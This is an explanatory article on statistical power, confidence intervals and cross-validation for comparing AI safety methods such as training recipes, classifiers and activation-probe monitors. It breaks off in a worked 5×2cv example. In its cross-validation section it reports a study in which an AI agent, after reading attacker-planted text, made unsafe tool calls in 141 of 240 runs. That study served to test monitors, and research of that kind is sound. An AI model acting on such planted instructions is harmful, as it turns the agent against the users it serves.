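# Statistical power and uncertainty when comparing AI safety methods

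## What a claim that one safety method beats another has to show

Papers that introduce an AI safety method usually compare it with an older one. A safety method is anything a developer does to make a model or system safer, such as using a new training recipe, screening requests with a classifier, monitoring an AI agent's actions, or adding a few lines to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). For chat models, the usual measure is the harm rate, the share of test prompts to which the model gives a response that a grader labels harmful. The gap between two methods is often only a few percentage points, and chance can produce a gap of that size. Statistical analysis shows which true differences are compatible with the data and, before any data are collected, how small a difference the planned study could detect.

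For example, a team might apply method A to one copy of a model and method B to another, then give both copies the same 400 harmful requests.

| | B harmful | B not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful | 26 | 22 | 48 |
| A not harmful | 6 | 346 | 352 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

Method A fails on 48 of the 400 requests, a harm rate of 12%, and method B fails on 32, a rate of 8%. Method B therefore has a third fewer failures, and the gap is four percentage points. The two methods have the same outcome on 372 requests, so the whole gap comes from the other 28. Statisticians call a prompt on which only one method fails a discordant pair. They call an analysis of per-prompt differences on shared prompts a paired comparison.

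### Sources of chance

B could come out four points ahead without being any safer than A. One reason is the choice of prompts. Another team collecting requests of the same kind would have ended up with a different 400, perhaps with fewer of the requests that happen to trip A alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a large unseen population and splits the score on question i into two parts, s_i = x_i + ε_i. Here x_i is the average score the model would get if it answered question i over and over, and ε_i is the luck of a single answer. For n independent questions the variance of the mean score is

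(Var(x) + E[σ_i²]) / n,

where Var(x) comes from the choice of questions and σ_i² is the variance of ε_i.

That second part exists because a language model normally picks its words at random from a set of probabilities, so it can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, at four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts did not get the same label every time. At temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely word, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding and noise in the grading. These figures count a move from refusal to partial compliance as a change, so fewer prompts would change if responses were labelled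 only harmful or harmless. For one of the models, though, a single response disagreed with the verdict from many samples 7.5% of the time, slightly more than the 7% of requests on which A and B differ in the invented example.

If A and B are training recipes, training adds random variation to the comparison. A different sample of training data would have produced a different model, and so would a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Dietterich, in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, lists both among four sources of variation that a sound test has to handle, along with the choice of test data and random errors in the labels. Adding or deleting a few training examples can change some kinds of classifier a great deal. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*,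 separated the two training sources in a study of lie detection that used probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They ran every configuration 64 times, once for each combination of eight draws of the data and eight seeds for the probe's training. Adding a system prompt to a finished model involves no training, so it doesn't add this variation.

Finally, the results depend on who or what labels the 800 responses. Two language models that Larsen used as graders gave the same label 89.1% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of unstable prompts was 32% with one grader and 27.3% with the other. Cruder graders can do worse. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) labelled a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. An outside audit checked 135 replies to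 harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

An error of that kind is a lasting bias, so a larger sample does not remove it. If method B taught the model to refuse in unlisted words, the rule would mark B down on 400 prompts and on 40,000. Published estimates of how much grading matters seem to conflict because some measure noise and others measure lasting bias. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports that sampling new responses added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as running the same panel of graders again. Running the same graders twice cannot reveal an offset that they have both times. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compares different graders and, at its default settings, attributes more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark score to their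 systematic offsets. One reason to grade A and B with the same grader is that an offset that raises both harm rates equally cancels when one subtracts them, but an offset that depends on a method's style of refusal remains.

### Trained models and training procedures

Which of these sources matter depends on the estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate. The 400 requests could support at least three different claims.

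| Claim | Sources of chance that bear on it |
|---|---|
| On these 400 requests, model B is less often harmful than model A | sampled responses, grader |
| On requests of this kind, model B is less often harmful than model A | prompts, sampled responses, grader |
| Recipe B produces less harmful models than recipe A | prompts, sampled responses, grader, training data, seed |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers how to generalize from a sample of requests, such as these 400, to all requests of the same kind. NIST's summary of the guidance, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The uncertainty about generalized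 accuracy is larger because it includes the uncertainty from selecting the test questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on the same data.

The step from models to recipes is older and, for safety research, more awkward. Dietterich sorts the statistical questions of machine learning into nine types. Four concern a classifier, a finished function that assigns inputs to classes, and another four concern a learning algorithm, which takes in data and puts out a classifier. (The ninth is about algorithms across several domains.) A company that sells an instrument for sorting blood cells needs the best classifier it can find, since it will build that one into the product. A company that sells an email program which learns each customer's idea of junk mail needs the best algorithm, since the program will train afresh for every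 customer. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, restate the distinction in a formula. Their target is

μ_n = E[L(Z_1, …, Z_n; Z_{n+1})],

where L is the loss on a new example Z_{n+1} after training on the n examples before it, and the average runs over the training set as well as the new example. For a comparison, L is the loss of one algorithm minus the loss of the other. Holding the training set fixed and averaging over new examples alone would give the error of one particular trained model.

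A developer choosing which of two finished models to release only needs to compare those two models. A researcher who recommends a fine-tuning recipe needs to compare recipes across training runs, because other people will use the recipe with their own data and seeds. The invented study trained one model per method, so its sample size for comparing recipes is one per method, however many test prompts it uses. Suppose that retraining with recipe A under new seeds gives harm rates from 9% to 15%, and that recipe B varies as much. Then the four-point gap could easily reflect a lucky run of B, and adding test prompts would only make the estimates for the same two models more precise.

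Selecting among runs also changes the estimand. Goyal and colleagues show the best of their 64 runs in one set of plots and the mean of all 64 in another. The mean estimates what an auditor should expect from training a probe once. The best run is picked by its score on the test set, so it is closer to what an auditor would get with very good luck.

### The statistical terms, applied to the example

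For the claim about models A and B on requests of this kind, the uncertainty in each harm rate can be measured by its standard error, which is the standard deviation the estimate would show if the team repeated the whole study many times. The standard error for a share p of n independent prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.6 percentage points for A's 12% and 1.4 for B's 8%. If we treat the two harm rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the gap is √(1.6² + 1.4²), or about 2.1 points.

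The formula works only if the prompts are independent. If the 400 requests were 100 requests in four wordings each, a model that refused one wording would tend to refuse the other three, so the set would hold less information than 400 independent requests. Each group of related prompts is called a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for clusters tripled the standard error.

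A confidence interval is a range built so that, over repeated studies, it contains the true value a stated share of the time. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. It runs from 8.8% to 15.2% for A, from 5.3% to 10.7% for B, and from −0.1 to 8.1 points for the gap. The interval for the gap just includes zero, but it ignores that both models faced the same requests, and a paired analysis gives a narrower one. Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value in practice. It falls below 95% when the standard error leaves out a source of chance relevant to the claim. Another way to build an interval is the bootstrap, which redraws 400 requests with replacement from the observed 400, recomputes the gap, repeats this a thousand times or more, and uses the spread of the resulting gaps.

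A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, normally that there is no difference. Here, the null hypothesis is that models A and B have equal harm rates over all requests of this kind. Dietterich's null hypothesis for learning algorithms is that the two algorithms have the same average error rate over randomly drawn training sets and test examples. The same 400 results can therefore bear on two different null hypotheses. The false positive rate, or type I error rate, is how often a test declares a difference when there is none. If A and B were the same model, a team testing at the 5% significance level should still declare a difference in about one study out of twenty. A team comparing two equivalent training recipes would declare a difference more often than that if its test ignored variation between training runs.

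The opposite mistake is to miss a real difference. A study's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. If the true harm rates are 12% for method A and 8% for method B, and a study has 50% power to detect a gap of that size, about half of the teams that ran it would find no significant difference, even though B is safer. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true difference that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%, at a stated significance level, usually 5%. It depends on the number of prompts and on how much the per-prompt differences vary. If a study with an MDE of six percentage points finds no significant difference, the true gap could still be four points.

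### Cross-validation and fixed prompt sets

The example has two finished models and a stock of prompts to test them on, but researchers who build probes, monitors and classifiers often train the detector themselves and have few labelled examples for both training and testing. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) reports a useful safety probe from as few as 50 training examples. Goyal and colleagues used between 100 and 3,000 transcripts. Setting aside a fifth of such a collection for testing leaves a very small test set, so researchers commonly use K-fold cross-validation.

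Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, used K-fold cross-validation on 240 recorded runs of an AI agent that had read text planted by an attacker. The agent then made an unsafe tool call in 141 runs and did not in the other 99. With K = 5, the procedure splits the 240 runs at random into five parts, or folds, of 48. It trains a monitor on four folds (192 runs), scores the remaining 48 runs, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. Every run then has a score from a monitor that was not trained on it. If e_i is the error on example i, the cross-validation estimate is the average, (e_1 + … + e_n)/n.

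Sinha compared a probe on the agent's activations with a classifier that uses only the words in the visible text. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe run scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The probe reached 0.853 (95% bootstrap interval 0.799 to 0.897) and the text classifier 0.855 (0.803 to 0.901). When Sinha kept all runs of the same user task in the same fold, so that no monitor was tested on a task it had trained on, the probe's average fell to 0.795 and the text classifier's to 0.780, reversing their order. With 240 runs, neither ordering gives much reason to prefer one monitor.

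Five different monitors produced those 240 scores, but a developer would deploy a sixth, trained on all the data. Cross-validation is therefore mainly useful for evaluating the training procedure. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, the estimate is closer to the average error over many possible training sets than to the error of the model in hand. Even as an estimate of that average, it is inexact, because each monitor learned from 192 runs instead of 240. Dietterich notes that this use requires assuming that performance changes smoothly with the amount of training data.

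The estimate also holds only for examples like those in the pool. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes to tell test questions from ordinary user messages and checked their stability with five-fold cross-validation. One probe labelled 98.8% of benchmark questions and none of the user messages as tests. When user messages were rewritten in benchmark format, it labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Finding this error required prompts from outside the training mix, which cross-validation does not use.

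Mishra and colleagues used both designs. They trained linear probes on 200 to 4,000 prompts, chose the probes' settings by five-fold cross-validation, and scored the finished probes on fixed test sets. On 600 held-out prompts from familiar sources, AUROC was at least 0.998. On 2,248 prompts reworded to disguise harmful requests and make harmless ones look alarming, the linear probe with the most training data had a median AUROC of 0.809 across 15 language models. They computed intervals for the differences between monitors by resampling the test prompts, so the intervals apply to the monitors as trained and don't include the variation that a different training set would cause.

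When a finished model is tested on a fixed set of unrelated prompts, the chance errors in its results are independent, so the standard error formula applies. Cross-validation breaks that condition because its training sets overlap. In Sinha's design, any two of the five training sets share 144 of their 192 runs, and each run is used once for testing and four times for training. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, therefore warn that the spread of the fold scores does not automatically measure uncertainty, because the folds are correlated and five of them provide less information than five independent studies would.

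## Proofs about cross-validation: why its variance cannot be estimated without bias

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula applied to the errors from one run can estimate the variance without bias for every distribution the data might have. A better standard error formula based on those errors therefore cannot correct for the overlap between training sets in all cases.

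### Three numbers determine the variance

With n examples in K folds of m = n/K each, the cross-validation estimate is the average of the n errors e_i. The variance of that average is the sum of all entries in the errors' covariance matrix, divided by n². For Sinha's 240 recorded agent runs, the matrix has 57,600 entries. If we treat the runs as independent draws from one population, and the learning algorithm ignores the order of its training examples, then reordering the data doesn't change the joint distribution of the errors. The entries therefore take only three values, depending on whether the two errors come from the same example, from different examples in the same fold, or from different folds.

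- s² is the variance of a single error.
- w is the covariance of two errors in the same fold. One trained model produced both, so an unlucky training set raises them together.
- g is the covariance of two errors in different folds. The two models share much of their training data, and each example helped to train the model that the other one tests.

The matrix has n entries equal to s², n(m − 1) equal to w and n(n − m) equal to g. The variance of the cross-validation estimate is therefore

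s²/n + (m − 1)w/n + (n − m)g/n.

With 240 runs in five folds, this comes to (s² + 47w + 192g)/240. The standard error formula for independent prompts keeps only s²/240. If w and g are each just 1% of s², the true variance is about 3.4 times s²/240, and the true standard error is about 1.8 times what the formula gives.

The same structure holds when e_i is algorithm A's loss minus algorithm B's loss on example i, with both algorithms trained on the same folds. Its consequences therefore apply to comparisons as well as to single scores.

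### The proof

Bengio and Grandvalet ask whether any estimator computed from the n errors of one run gives the right value for this variance on average, whatever distribution the data come from.

The proof expands the estimator as a power series in the errors, with a constant, terms in e_i, terms in e_i e_j, terms in e_i e_j e_k and so on. The true variance depends only on the variances and covariances of the errors. Two distributions can agree on those and differ in their third moments, so an estimator with a third-order term could be unbiased for one and biased for the other. The same argument rules out every other order except the second, so only products of two errors can remain.

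The expected value of a product e_i e_j is the covariance of the two errors plus μ², where μ is the expected error. Let a be the total weight that the estimator puts on squares e_i², b the total weight on products within a fold, and c the total weight on products across folds. The expected value of the estimator is

a(s² + μ²) + b(w + μ²) + c(g + μ²).

For this to equal the true variance whatever the values of s², w, g and μ, four equations have to hold:

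na = 1, nb = m − 1, nc = n − m, and a + b + c = 0.

The last equation makes the μ² terms cancel. But the other three give values of a, b and c that add up to 1 (in the example, 1/240 + 47/240 + 192/240 = 1), so no choice of weights satisfies all four.

The square of the cross-validation average satisfies the equations for a, b and c, and its expected value is the variance plus μ². Removing the μ² requires an unbiased estimate of μ², such as the product of two uncorrelated errors. But in cross-validation on one dataset, any two different errors have covariance w or g, and both are unknown.

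Bengio and Grandvalet also give a geometric account. They split the n errors into uncorrelated parts, of which n − K describe differences between examples in the same fold, K − 1 describe differences between fold averages, and one is the overall average. In the example, these counts are 235, 4 and 1. We can estimate a variance from 235 draws or even from 4, but not from the single draw of the overall average.

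Researchers often repeat cross-validation with new random folds and look at how much the average changes. The repeats don't provide a second independent sample, because they all use the same 240 runs. If those runs are unusually easy to classify, every repeat will overestimate performance by about the same amount.

Changing K does not help either. With K = n (leave-one-out cross-validation), the equation for b drops out, but the remaining ones still conflict. With K = 2, the training sets no longer overlap, but each fold is the training set for the other, so g is still not zero. If the researcher knew that g was zero, as it is when each model has its own training and test data, the equation for c would disappear. Then c could be −m/n, and an unbiased estimator would exist. Nadeau and Bengio proved a related result for random train-test splits, which *The out-of-source error in multi-source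 cross validation-type procedures* (2016) restates. They showed that no estimator that combines the losses linearly or quadratically is unbiased in general.

### How large the bias can be

To get a standard error for a cross-validation score, researchers often estimate the score's variance as the sample variance of the K fold averages divided by K. *Estimating the Standard Error of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators of Classification Rules Performance* (Yousef, 2019) shows that the bias of this estimate is exactly −g. If w and g are each 1% of s² in the 240-run example, the estimate averages 29% of the true variance.

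The theoretical bounds on g are very loose. For a single algorithm or a comparison, w can lie anywhere from 0 to s², and g can range from somewhat below zero to s². Bengio and Grandvalet therefore measured the three components by simulation. They fitted least-squares regression to 30 Gaussian features, using ten folds and training sets of 60 to 600 examples. When the training sets were small, g contributed a great deal to the variance. With large training sets, the algorithm learned nearly the same function from each one, and s² accounted for most of the remaining variance.

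When 5% of the examples were outliers from a distribution with 100 times the variance, however, the contribution of g was of the same order as that of s², even at 20 training examples per fitted parameter. Ignoring the covariances would then produce a bias about as large as the variance itself.

A linear probe has one weight for each activation it reads, often thousands, so 240 runs provide far less than one example per weight. This ratio is less informative for a regularized probe than for least squares, but g was small only in cases with many examples per parameter and no outliers. Still, a biased formula can be the best one available. In Yousef's simulations, the usual formulas did better than a more principled estimator that Yousef had derived from influence functions (measures of how much one observation moves a statistic).

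### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to estimators that are unbiased for all distributions and use only the errors from one K-fold run. It does not rule out consistent estimators, which approach the true variance as the data grow even if they are biased at every sample size. It also does not rule out estimators that make assumptions about the learning algorithm or use more than the K trained models.

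Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, proved that the variance can be estimated consistently under an assumption about stability. The loss stability, γ, is the expected squared change in the loss on a new test example when one training example is replaced with a fresh draw and the model is retrained, after subtracting the change in the model's average loss. The variance σ² is taken across test examples, after averaging the loss on each one over training sets. If γ is small compared with σ²/n, the cross-validation error is approximately normal around its target in large samples, with variance σ²/n. The sample variance of the errors within the folds is then a consistent estimate of σ². Under a slightly stronger condition, so is the sample variance of all n errors.

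For errors that are either 0 or 1, the variance estimate from all n errors is p(1 − p), where p is the cross-validated error rate. A monitor that misclassifies 48 of 240 runs has p = 20% and a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/240), or 2.6 percentage points. This is the same formula as for a finished model tested on 240 independent prompts.

The interval from Bayle and colleagues can be correct without w and g because it has a different target. Bengio and Grandvalet's variance measures how far the estimate strays from the training procedure's average error over all possible datasets, while the interval covers the average error of the K models trained in this run. If an unlucky dataset makes all five monitors worse, the estimate and the interval's target both rise, and the distance between them need not grow. Someone who wants to know how well the training procedure works on other people's data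 still needs to account for variation between training datasets, which the interval leaves out.

Austern and Zhou (2020), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*, kept the procedure's expected error as the target. Their variance includes the variation between trained models, and their theorem requires stricter conditions. According to Bayle and colleagues, these conditions limit the effect of replacing one training example and of replacing two together, and they require that the variance not shrink to zero. Austern and Zhou also proposed a standard error for this target, but computing it requires repeating leave-one-out cross-validation on datasets of half the size, which Bates and colleagues judge infeasible for most learning algorithms.

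Many familiar methods have suitable loss stability, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and, under standard assumptions, stochastic gradient descent. But these results are for large samples and don't establish whether 240 examples are enough. Guarantees for finite samples exist, but when Bayle and colleagues computed one for ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared coefficients), its narrowest interval was 91 times as wide as the widest interval from their own method. The K-fold estimate can also fail to converge to an algorithm's true risk even when the algorithm is uniformly stable, a common and fairly strong requirement. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2022) constructed such cases in *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*, and they recommend a version with a bias correction.

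An unbiased estimator becomes possible with smaller training sets. *A U-Statistic Estimator for the Variance of Resampling-Based Error Estimators* (Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues, 2013) averages the error difference between two algorithms over every possible choice of t training examples and one test example, and gives an unbiased estimator of that average's variance whenever n ≥ 2t + 2. This condition addresses the obstacle in Bengio and Grandvalet's proof because it leaves enough examples for two disjoint groups of t + 1. The two groups give independent measurements of the difference, and the product of those measurements is an unbiased estimate of its squared mean.

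K-fold cross-validation never meets the condition, because it trains on at least half of the data. With 240 runs, the largest permissible training size t is 119. Two-fold cross-validation trains on 120, one too many, and Sinha's five-fold design trained on 192. A researcher who uses the unbiased estimator therefore compares the algorithms' performance with less than half of the available data, and their ranking may differ with all of it. There are also far too many subsets to evaluate them all, so in practice researchers have to approximate the average with a random selection.

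### Which error cross-validation estimates

Bates and colleagues proved that the cross-validation estimate is closer to a procedure's average error than to the error of the model in hand. Their proof relies on the fact that, when ordinary least squares is used to fit a linear model with fixed input features and normal noise of constant variance, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes. The fitted model's true error depends only on the coefficients, and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, so the estimate is independent of the model's true error given the inputs.

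Suppose two teams have the same inputs but separate draws of the noise in the outcomes. Each team could use the other's cross-validation score to estimate its own model's error with no loss of accuracy. This result holds for any number of folds, K, and the same argument applies to a single train-test split and the bootstrap.

If the number of features stays fixed while the number of examples, n, grows, the fitted model's error and the average error across training sets converge so quickly that the choice between them stops mattering. If the number of features grows in proportion to n, the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the fitted model's error falls to zero. With a fixed number of folds, the estimate can then also have a bias that doesn't shrink as n grows, because the models in the folds train on fewer examples than the final one does. The proof requires squared-error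 loss and more examples than features, so it applies only by analogy to a regularized probe with thousands of inputs.

Bates and colleagues nevertheless built their intervals around the error of the fitted model, because they found a way to estimate the mean squared error for that target but not for the average. Their method, nested cross-validation, runs cross-validation repeatedly inside parts of the data. They prove that its estimate of mean squared error is unbiased. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the method trains many more models than a single K-fold run.

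### Stable algorithms can give an unstable comparison

Two algorithms may each satisfy the stability condition while their difference does not. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, define relative stability as

r = nγ/σ²,

where n is now the size of each training set. For a single algorithm, γ and σ² describe its loss, and for a comparison they describe the loss of one algorithm minus the loss of the other. The algorithm or comparison is relatively stable if r goes to zero as n grows. This is the condition behind the 2020 intervals, and the denominator is what causes trouble. When two algorithms learn increasingly similar functions, the difference between their losses shrinks on every test example and σ² goes to zero. A small γ is then no longer enough.

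Their main example is the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and sets some of them exactly to zero. They compare two Lasso fits whose penalties differ by a constant. The features are independent and Gaussian, and the true relationship is linear with at least one coefficient equal to zero. They first prove the result for soft-thresholding, a simpler related method that moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero.

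| | σ² | γ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft-thresholding fit | constant | 1/n² | 1/n |
| Two soft-thresholding fits with slightly different penalties | 1/n² | at least 1/n^2.5 | at least √n |
| Two ridge regression fits with slightly different penalties (simulated) | 1/n² | 1/n⁴ | 1/n |

The entries give rates of growth or decline with n and leave out constants. As with soft-thresholding, a single Lasso fit is relatively stable, but when two Lasso fits are compared, r grows at least as fast as √n. More data therefore makes the comparison less stable, as measured by r.

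A rough calculation explains the rate for soft-thresholding when the penalty is of order √n, the size that tuning selected in their simulations. The cut-off for setting a coefficient to zero is then of order 1/√n. The noise in a least-squares coefficient whose true value is zero is the same size, so whether that coefficient is set to zero depends on chance, however large n is. Replacing one training example moves the least-squares coefficient by about 1/n, so it crosses the cut-off with probability of about 1/√n. When it crosses, the difference between the two fits changes by about 1/n. The expected squared change is therefore about 1/√n × 1/n², or 1/n^2.5.

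Bayle and colleagues simulated data from a model with four non-zero coefficients and six zeros, using ten folds and between 100 and 100,000 examples in total. The usual variance estimate was accurate for a single Lasso but too small for the comparison, so the intervals for the difference were too narrow. The problem persisted at the largest sample sizes and when they chose the penalty with an inner round of cross-validation.

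An older view, which Bates and colleagues attribute to Yang (2007) and Wager (2020), holds that comparing two models is easier than estimating the error of either. The usual reason is that both models are tested on the same hard and easy examples, so much of the noise cancels in the difference. The Lasso result is consistent with this. This cancellation makes σ² small, and the estimated difference can be very precise in absolute terms. But most of the remaining variation comes from training, which the interval does not account for, so a researcher may have a good estimate of the difference with a misleading error bar. This is less of a concern when the two methods keep making clearly different predictions, because σ² need not vanish.

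Some comparisons avoid this failure. In the simulations, comparisons of ridge regressions were stable, and so were comparisons of soft-thresholding fits when none of the true coefficients was zero. The proof covers the Lasso and soft-thresholding under one kind of data distribution, and it is not known whether relative instability always invalidates the intervals. The 2020 experiments by Bayle and colleagues provide some evidence from other algorithms. With a weakly regularized neural network and a random forest of deep trees, every test for a difference except the one based on a single train-test split had a false positive rate above its nominal level, although the intervals for each algorithm alone remained good. Comparisons between close variants of one method, such as two sparse probes with different penalties, most resemble the Lasso example.

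Bayle and colleagues offer a fallback that requires only that each algorithm be stable by itself. If [L₁, U₁] and [L₂, U₂] are 97.5% intervals for the two error rates, then [L₁ − U₂, U₁ − L₂] is a 95% interval for their difference. Suppose that monitor A misclassifies 48 of 240 runs and monitor B 36, a gap of five percentage points, and that A alone is wrong on 20 runs and B alone on 8. The usual interval, based on the per-run differences, runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points, and the fallback from −6 to 16. The fallback is so wide because it doesn't account for the positive correlation between the two error rates, and it would fail to detect many real improvements.

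### An exact formula for the variance

Bengio and Grandvalet's three covariances do not show how the variance depends on the way a researcher splits the data. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derived a formula that does, and that holds exactly at every sample size for any scheme that trains on the same number of examples in each split. Each example affects the result through its own error when it is in the test set and through the models that it helps to train. Let v_i be example i's share of all test evaluations and u_i its share of all training use, so that the v_i add up to 1 and the u_i do too. For a given set of splits, the variance is

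V Σv_i² + T Σu_i² + 2C Σv_i u_i + the joint effects of two or more examples.

V is the variance, across examples, of an example's expected error when it is tested. T is the variance of an example's effect on the expected performance of models trained on it, scaled by the size of the training set. C is the covariance between these two quantities.

K-fold cross-validation tests every example once and trains on it K − 1 times, so every v_i and every u_i equals 1/n. The formula then reduces to (V + T + 2C)/n plus the joint effects. Uneven shares can only increase the part of the variance that comes from single examples. If the joint effects are small compared with 1/n, no other scheme with the same training size has a lower variance at order 1/n. This is what O'Connell and Speiser mean when they call K-fold optimal at first order. Repeated random splits test some examples more often than others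 by chance. For ten random splits into 90% training and 10% test data, the V term is 1.9 times as large as in ten-fold cross-validation, although both schemes train ten models.

For average errors, K has no effect on the first-order variance as long as each fit depends only on its own training data. O'Connell and Speiser find that leave-one-out has the lowest variance of any K-fold scheme under fairly ordinary conditions, chiefly that a larger training set does not make the estimate more variable across datasets. This contradicts the common belief that leave-one-out has a high variance because its training sets overlap so much. AUROC is an exception if the researcher computes it separately in each fold, because it then compares unsafe and safe runs only within the same fold. Sinha's 141 unsafe and 99 safe runs form 13,959 pairs, and five balanced folds would include only a fifth of them.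 More folds mean fewer comparisons, so an intermediate K can be best.

The usual standard error is based on the sample variance of the n errors divided by n, which estimates V/n and omits the (T + 2C)/n in the formula. The omitted part disappears in large samples if the model was trained to minimize the same smooth loss that the researcher reports, as with logistic regression scored by log-loss. This argument does not extend to AUROC, which Sinha and many others report for probes. In a simulation that scored predicted probabilities by their squared error, the omitted part made up 45% of the first-order variance. C can be negative, so in other cases the usual standard error may be too large. Rerunning K-fold with new splits does not help estimate the omitted part, because the spread of the reruns reflects only the noise from splitting.

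The formula does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because V, T and C are properties of the population and the formula gives no way to calculate them from the errors of one run. O'Connell and Speiser list practical estimators of these components for complex learning procedures as future work. Existing corrections, such as Nadeau and Bengio's corrected t-test, are accurate at first order only when T and C are related in a particular way.

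The formula does not account for variation between random seeds. O'Connell and Speiser assume that any randomness in the training algorithm is either fixed or averaged out, so their variance covers only the choice of data and splits. Bayle and colleagues also take the seed as given in their 2020 theorems, and Fuchs and colleagues allow only deterministic algorithms. A standard error derived from any of these results would leave out the variation between training runs that use the same data but different seeds.

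## Simulations of significance tests: corrected t-tests and their rivals

No formula applied to one cross-validation run gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for all data, so every significance test on such results is an approximation. Researchers check these tests by simulation. To measure the false positive rate, they draw many datasets on which two learning algorithms have the same average error, run the test on each, and count how often the result is significant. Then they make one algorithm better by a known amount and count again to measure the power. With 500 datasets, a false positive rate of 10% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is small enough to identify a bad test but too large to rank two good ones.

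### Dietterich's five tests

Dietterich compared five tests in this way. Two need only one trained classifier from each algorithm. McNemar's test uses only the test examples that exactly one of the two classifiers gets wrong, while the test for a difference of two proportions treats the two error rates as if they came from separate test sets. The resampled t-test repeatedly splits the data at random into two thirds for training and one third for testing, then applies a paired t-test to the differences between the algorithms' error rates. The cross-validated t-test takes its differences from the folds of 10-fold cross-validation instead. Dietterich's own proposal, 5×2cv, uses five rounds of two-fold cross-validation.

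Dietterich's first simulation drew errors from preset probabilities instead of training real algorithms. Each example had a probability that a classifier trained on a random training set would get it wrong. For algorithm A, this probability was half the target error rate on one half of the population and one and a half times the target on the other. For algorithm B, the halves were swapped. With a target of 10%, for example, each algorithm has an error rate of 5% on one half and 15% on the other, so both average 10%. A sample with slightly too many examples from one half then makes one algorithm look better.

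The resampled t-test produced far too many false positives under these conditions. All its splits come from the same sample, so if that sample happens to favour one algorithm, the splits tend to favour it too, but the formula treats them as independent. The false positive rate rose as Dietterich added splits. The proportions test also produced too many false positives, especially when the algorithms had high error rates.

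The first simulation left out the effect of overlapping training sets, so Dietterich ran a second one with real algorithms on three datasets. It compared C4.5, which builds decision trees, with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new example the label of the most similar training example. To make them equally accurate, Dietterich weakened the better one, either by distorting the nearest-neighbour classifier's measure of similarity or by making the tree give random wrong answers. In this simulation, the cross-validated t-test's false positive rate was up to twice its target.

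| Test | Training runs per algorithm | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar | 1 | never above target | slightly below 5×2cv |
| Difference of proportions | 1 | too many in the first simulation, acceptable on real data | low |
| Resampled t | one per split | far too many | not measured |
| 10-fold cross-validated t | 10 | up to twice the target | highest |
| 5×2cv | 10 | acceptable | highest of the acceptable tests |

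Dietterich recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that can be run only once and the 5×2cv test for those that can be run ten times. None of the tests was very sensitive on datasets of a few hundred examples. On the letter-recognition task, they detected a gap of at least ten percentage points only about a third of the time. Dietterich called the conclusions tentative because they rest on two algorithms and three datasets.

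### The 5×2cv test and its F-test variant

The test works as follows.

1. Divide the data at random into two equal halves.
2. Train both algorithms on the first half, test them on the second, and call the difference in error rates p₁.
3. Swap the halves to get p₂.
4. With p̄ as the average of p₁ and p₂, compute s² = (p₁ − p̄)² + (p₂ − p̄)².
5. Repeat with new random halves until there are five values of s².
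6. Divide the p₁ of the first round by the square root of the average s², and compare the result with a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. At the 5% level the threshold is 2.57.

Dietterich's test computes ten differences but puts only one of them in the numerator, because he had traced the false positives of the ordinary cross-validated test mainly to its numerator. When training sets overlapped, the variance was only slightly too small, but the average over the folds was occasionally very far off. Replacing that average with a single difference made the statistic behave well. Two-fold splits provide large test sets and training sets with no examples in common. Dietterich settled on five rounds because both fewer and more gave additional false positives. With fewer rounds the variance estimate is noisy, and with more rounds the dependence between them becomes a problem.

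Suppose that two probes produce these differences, in percentage points:

| Round | p₁ | p₂ | s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

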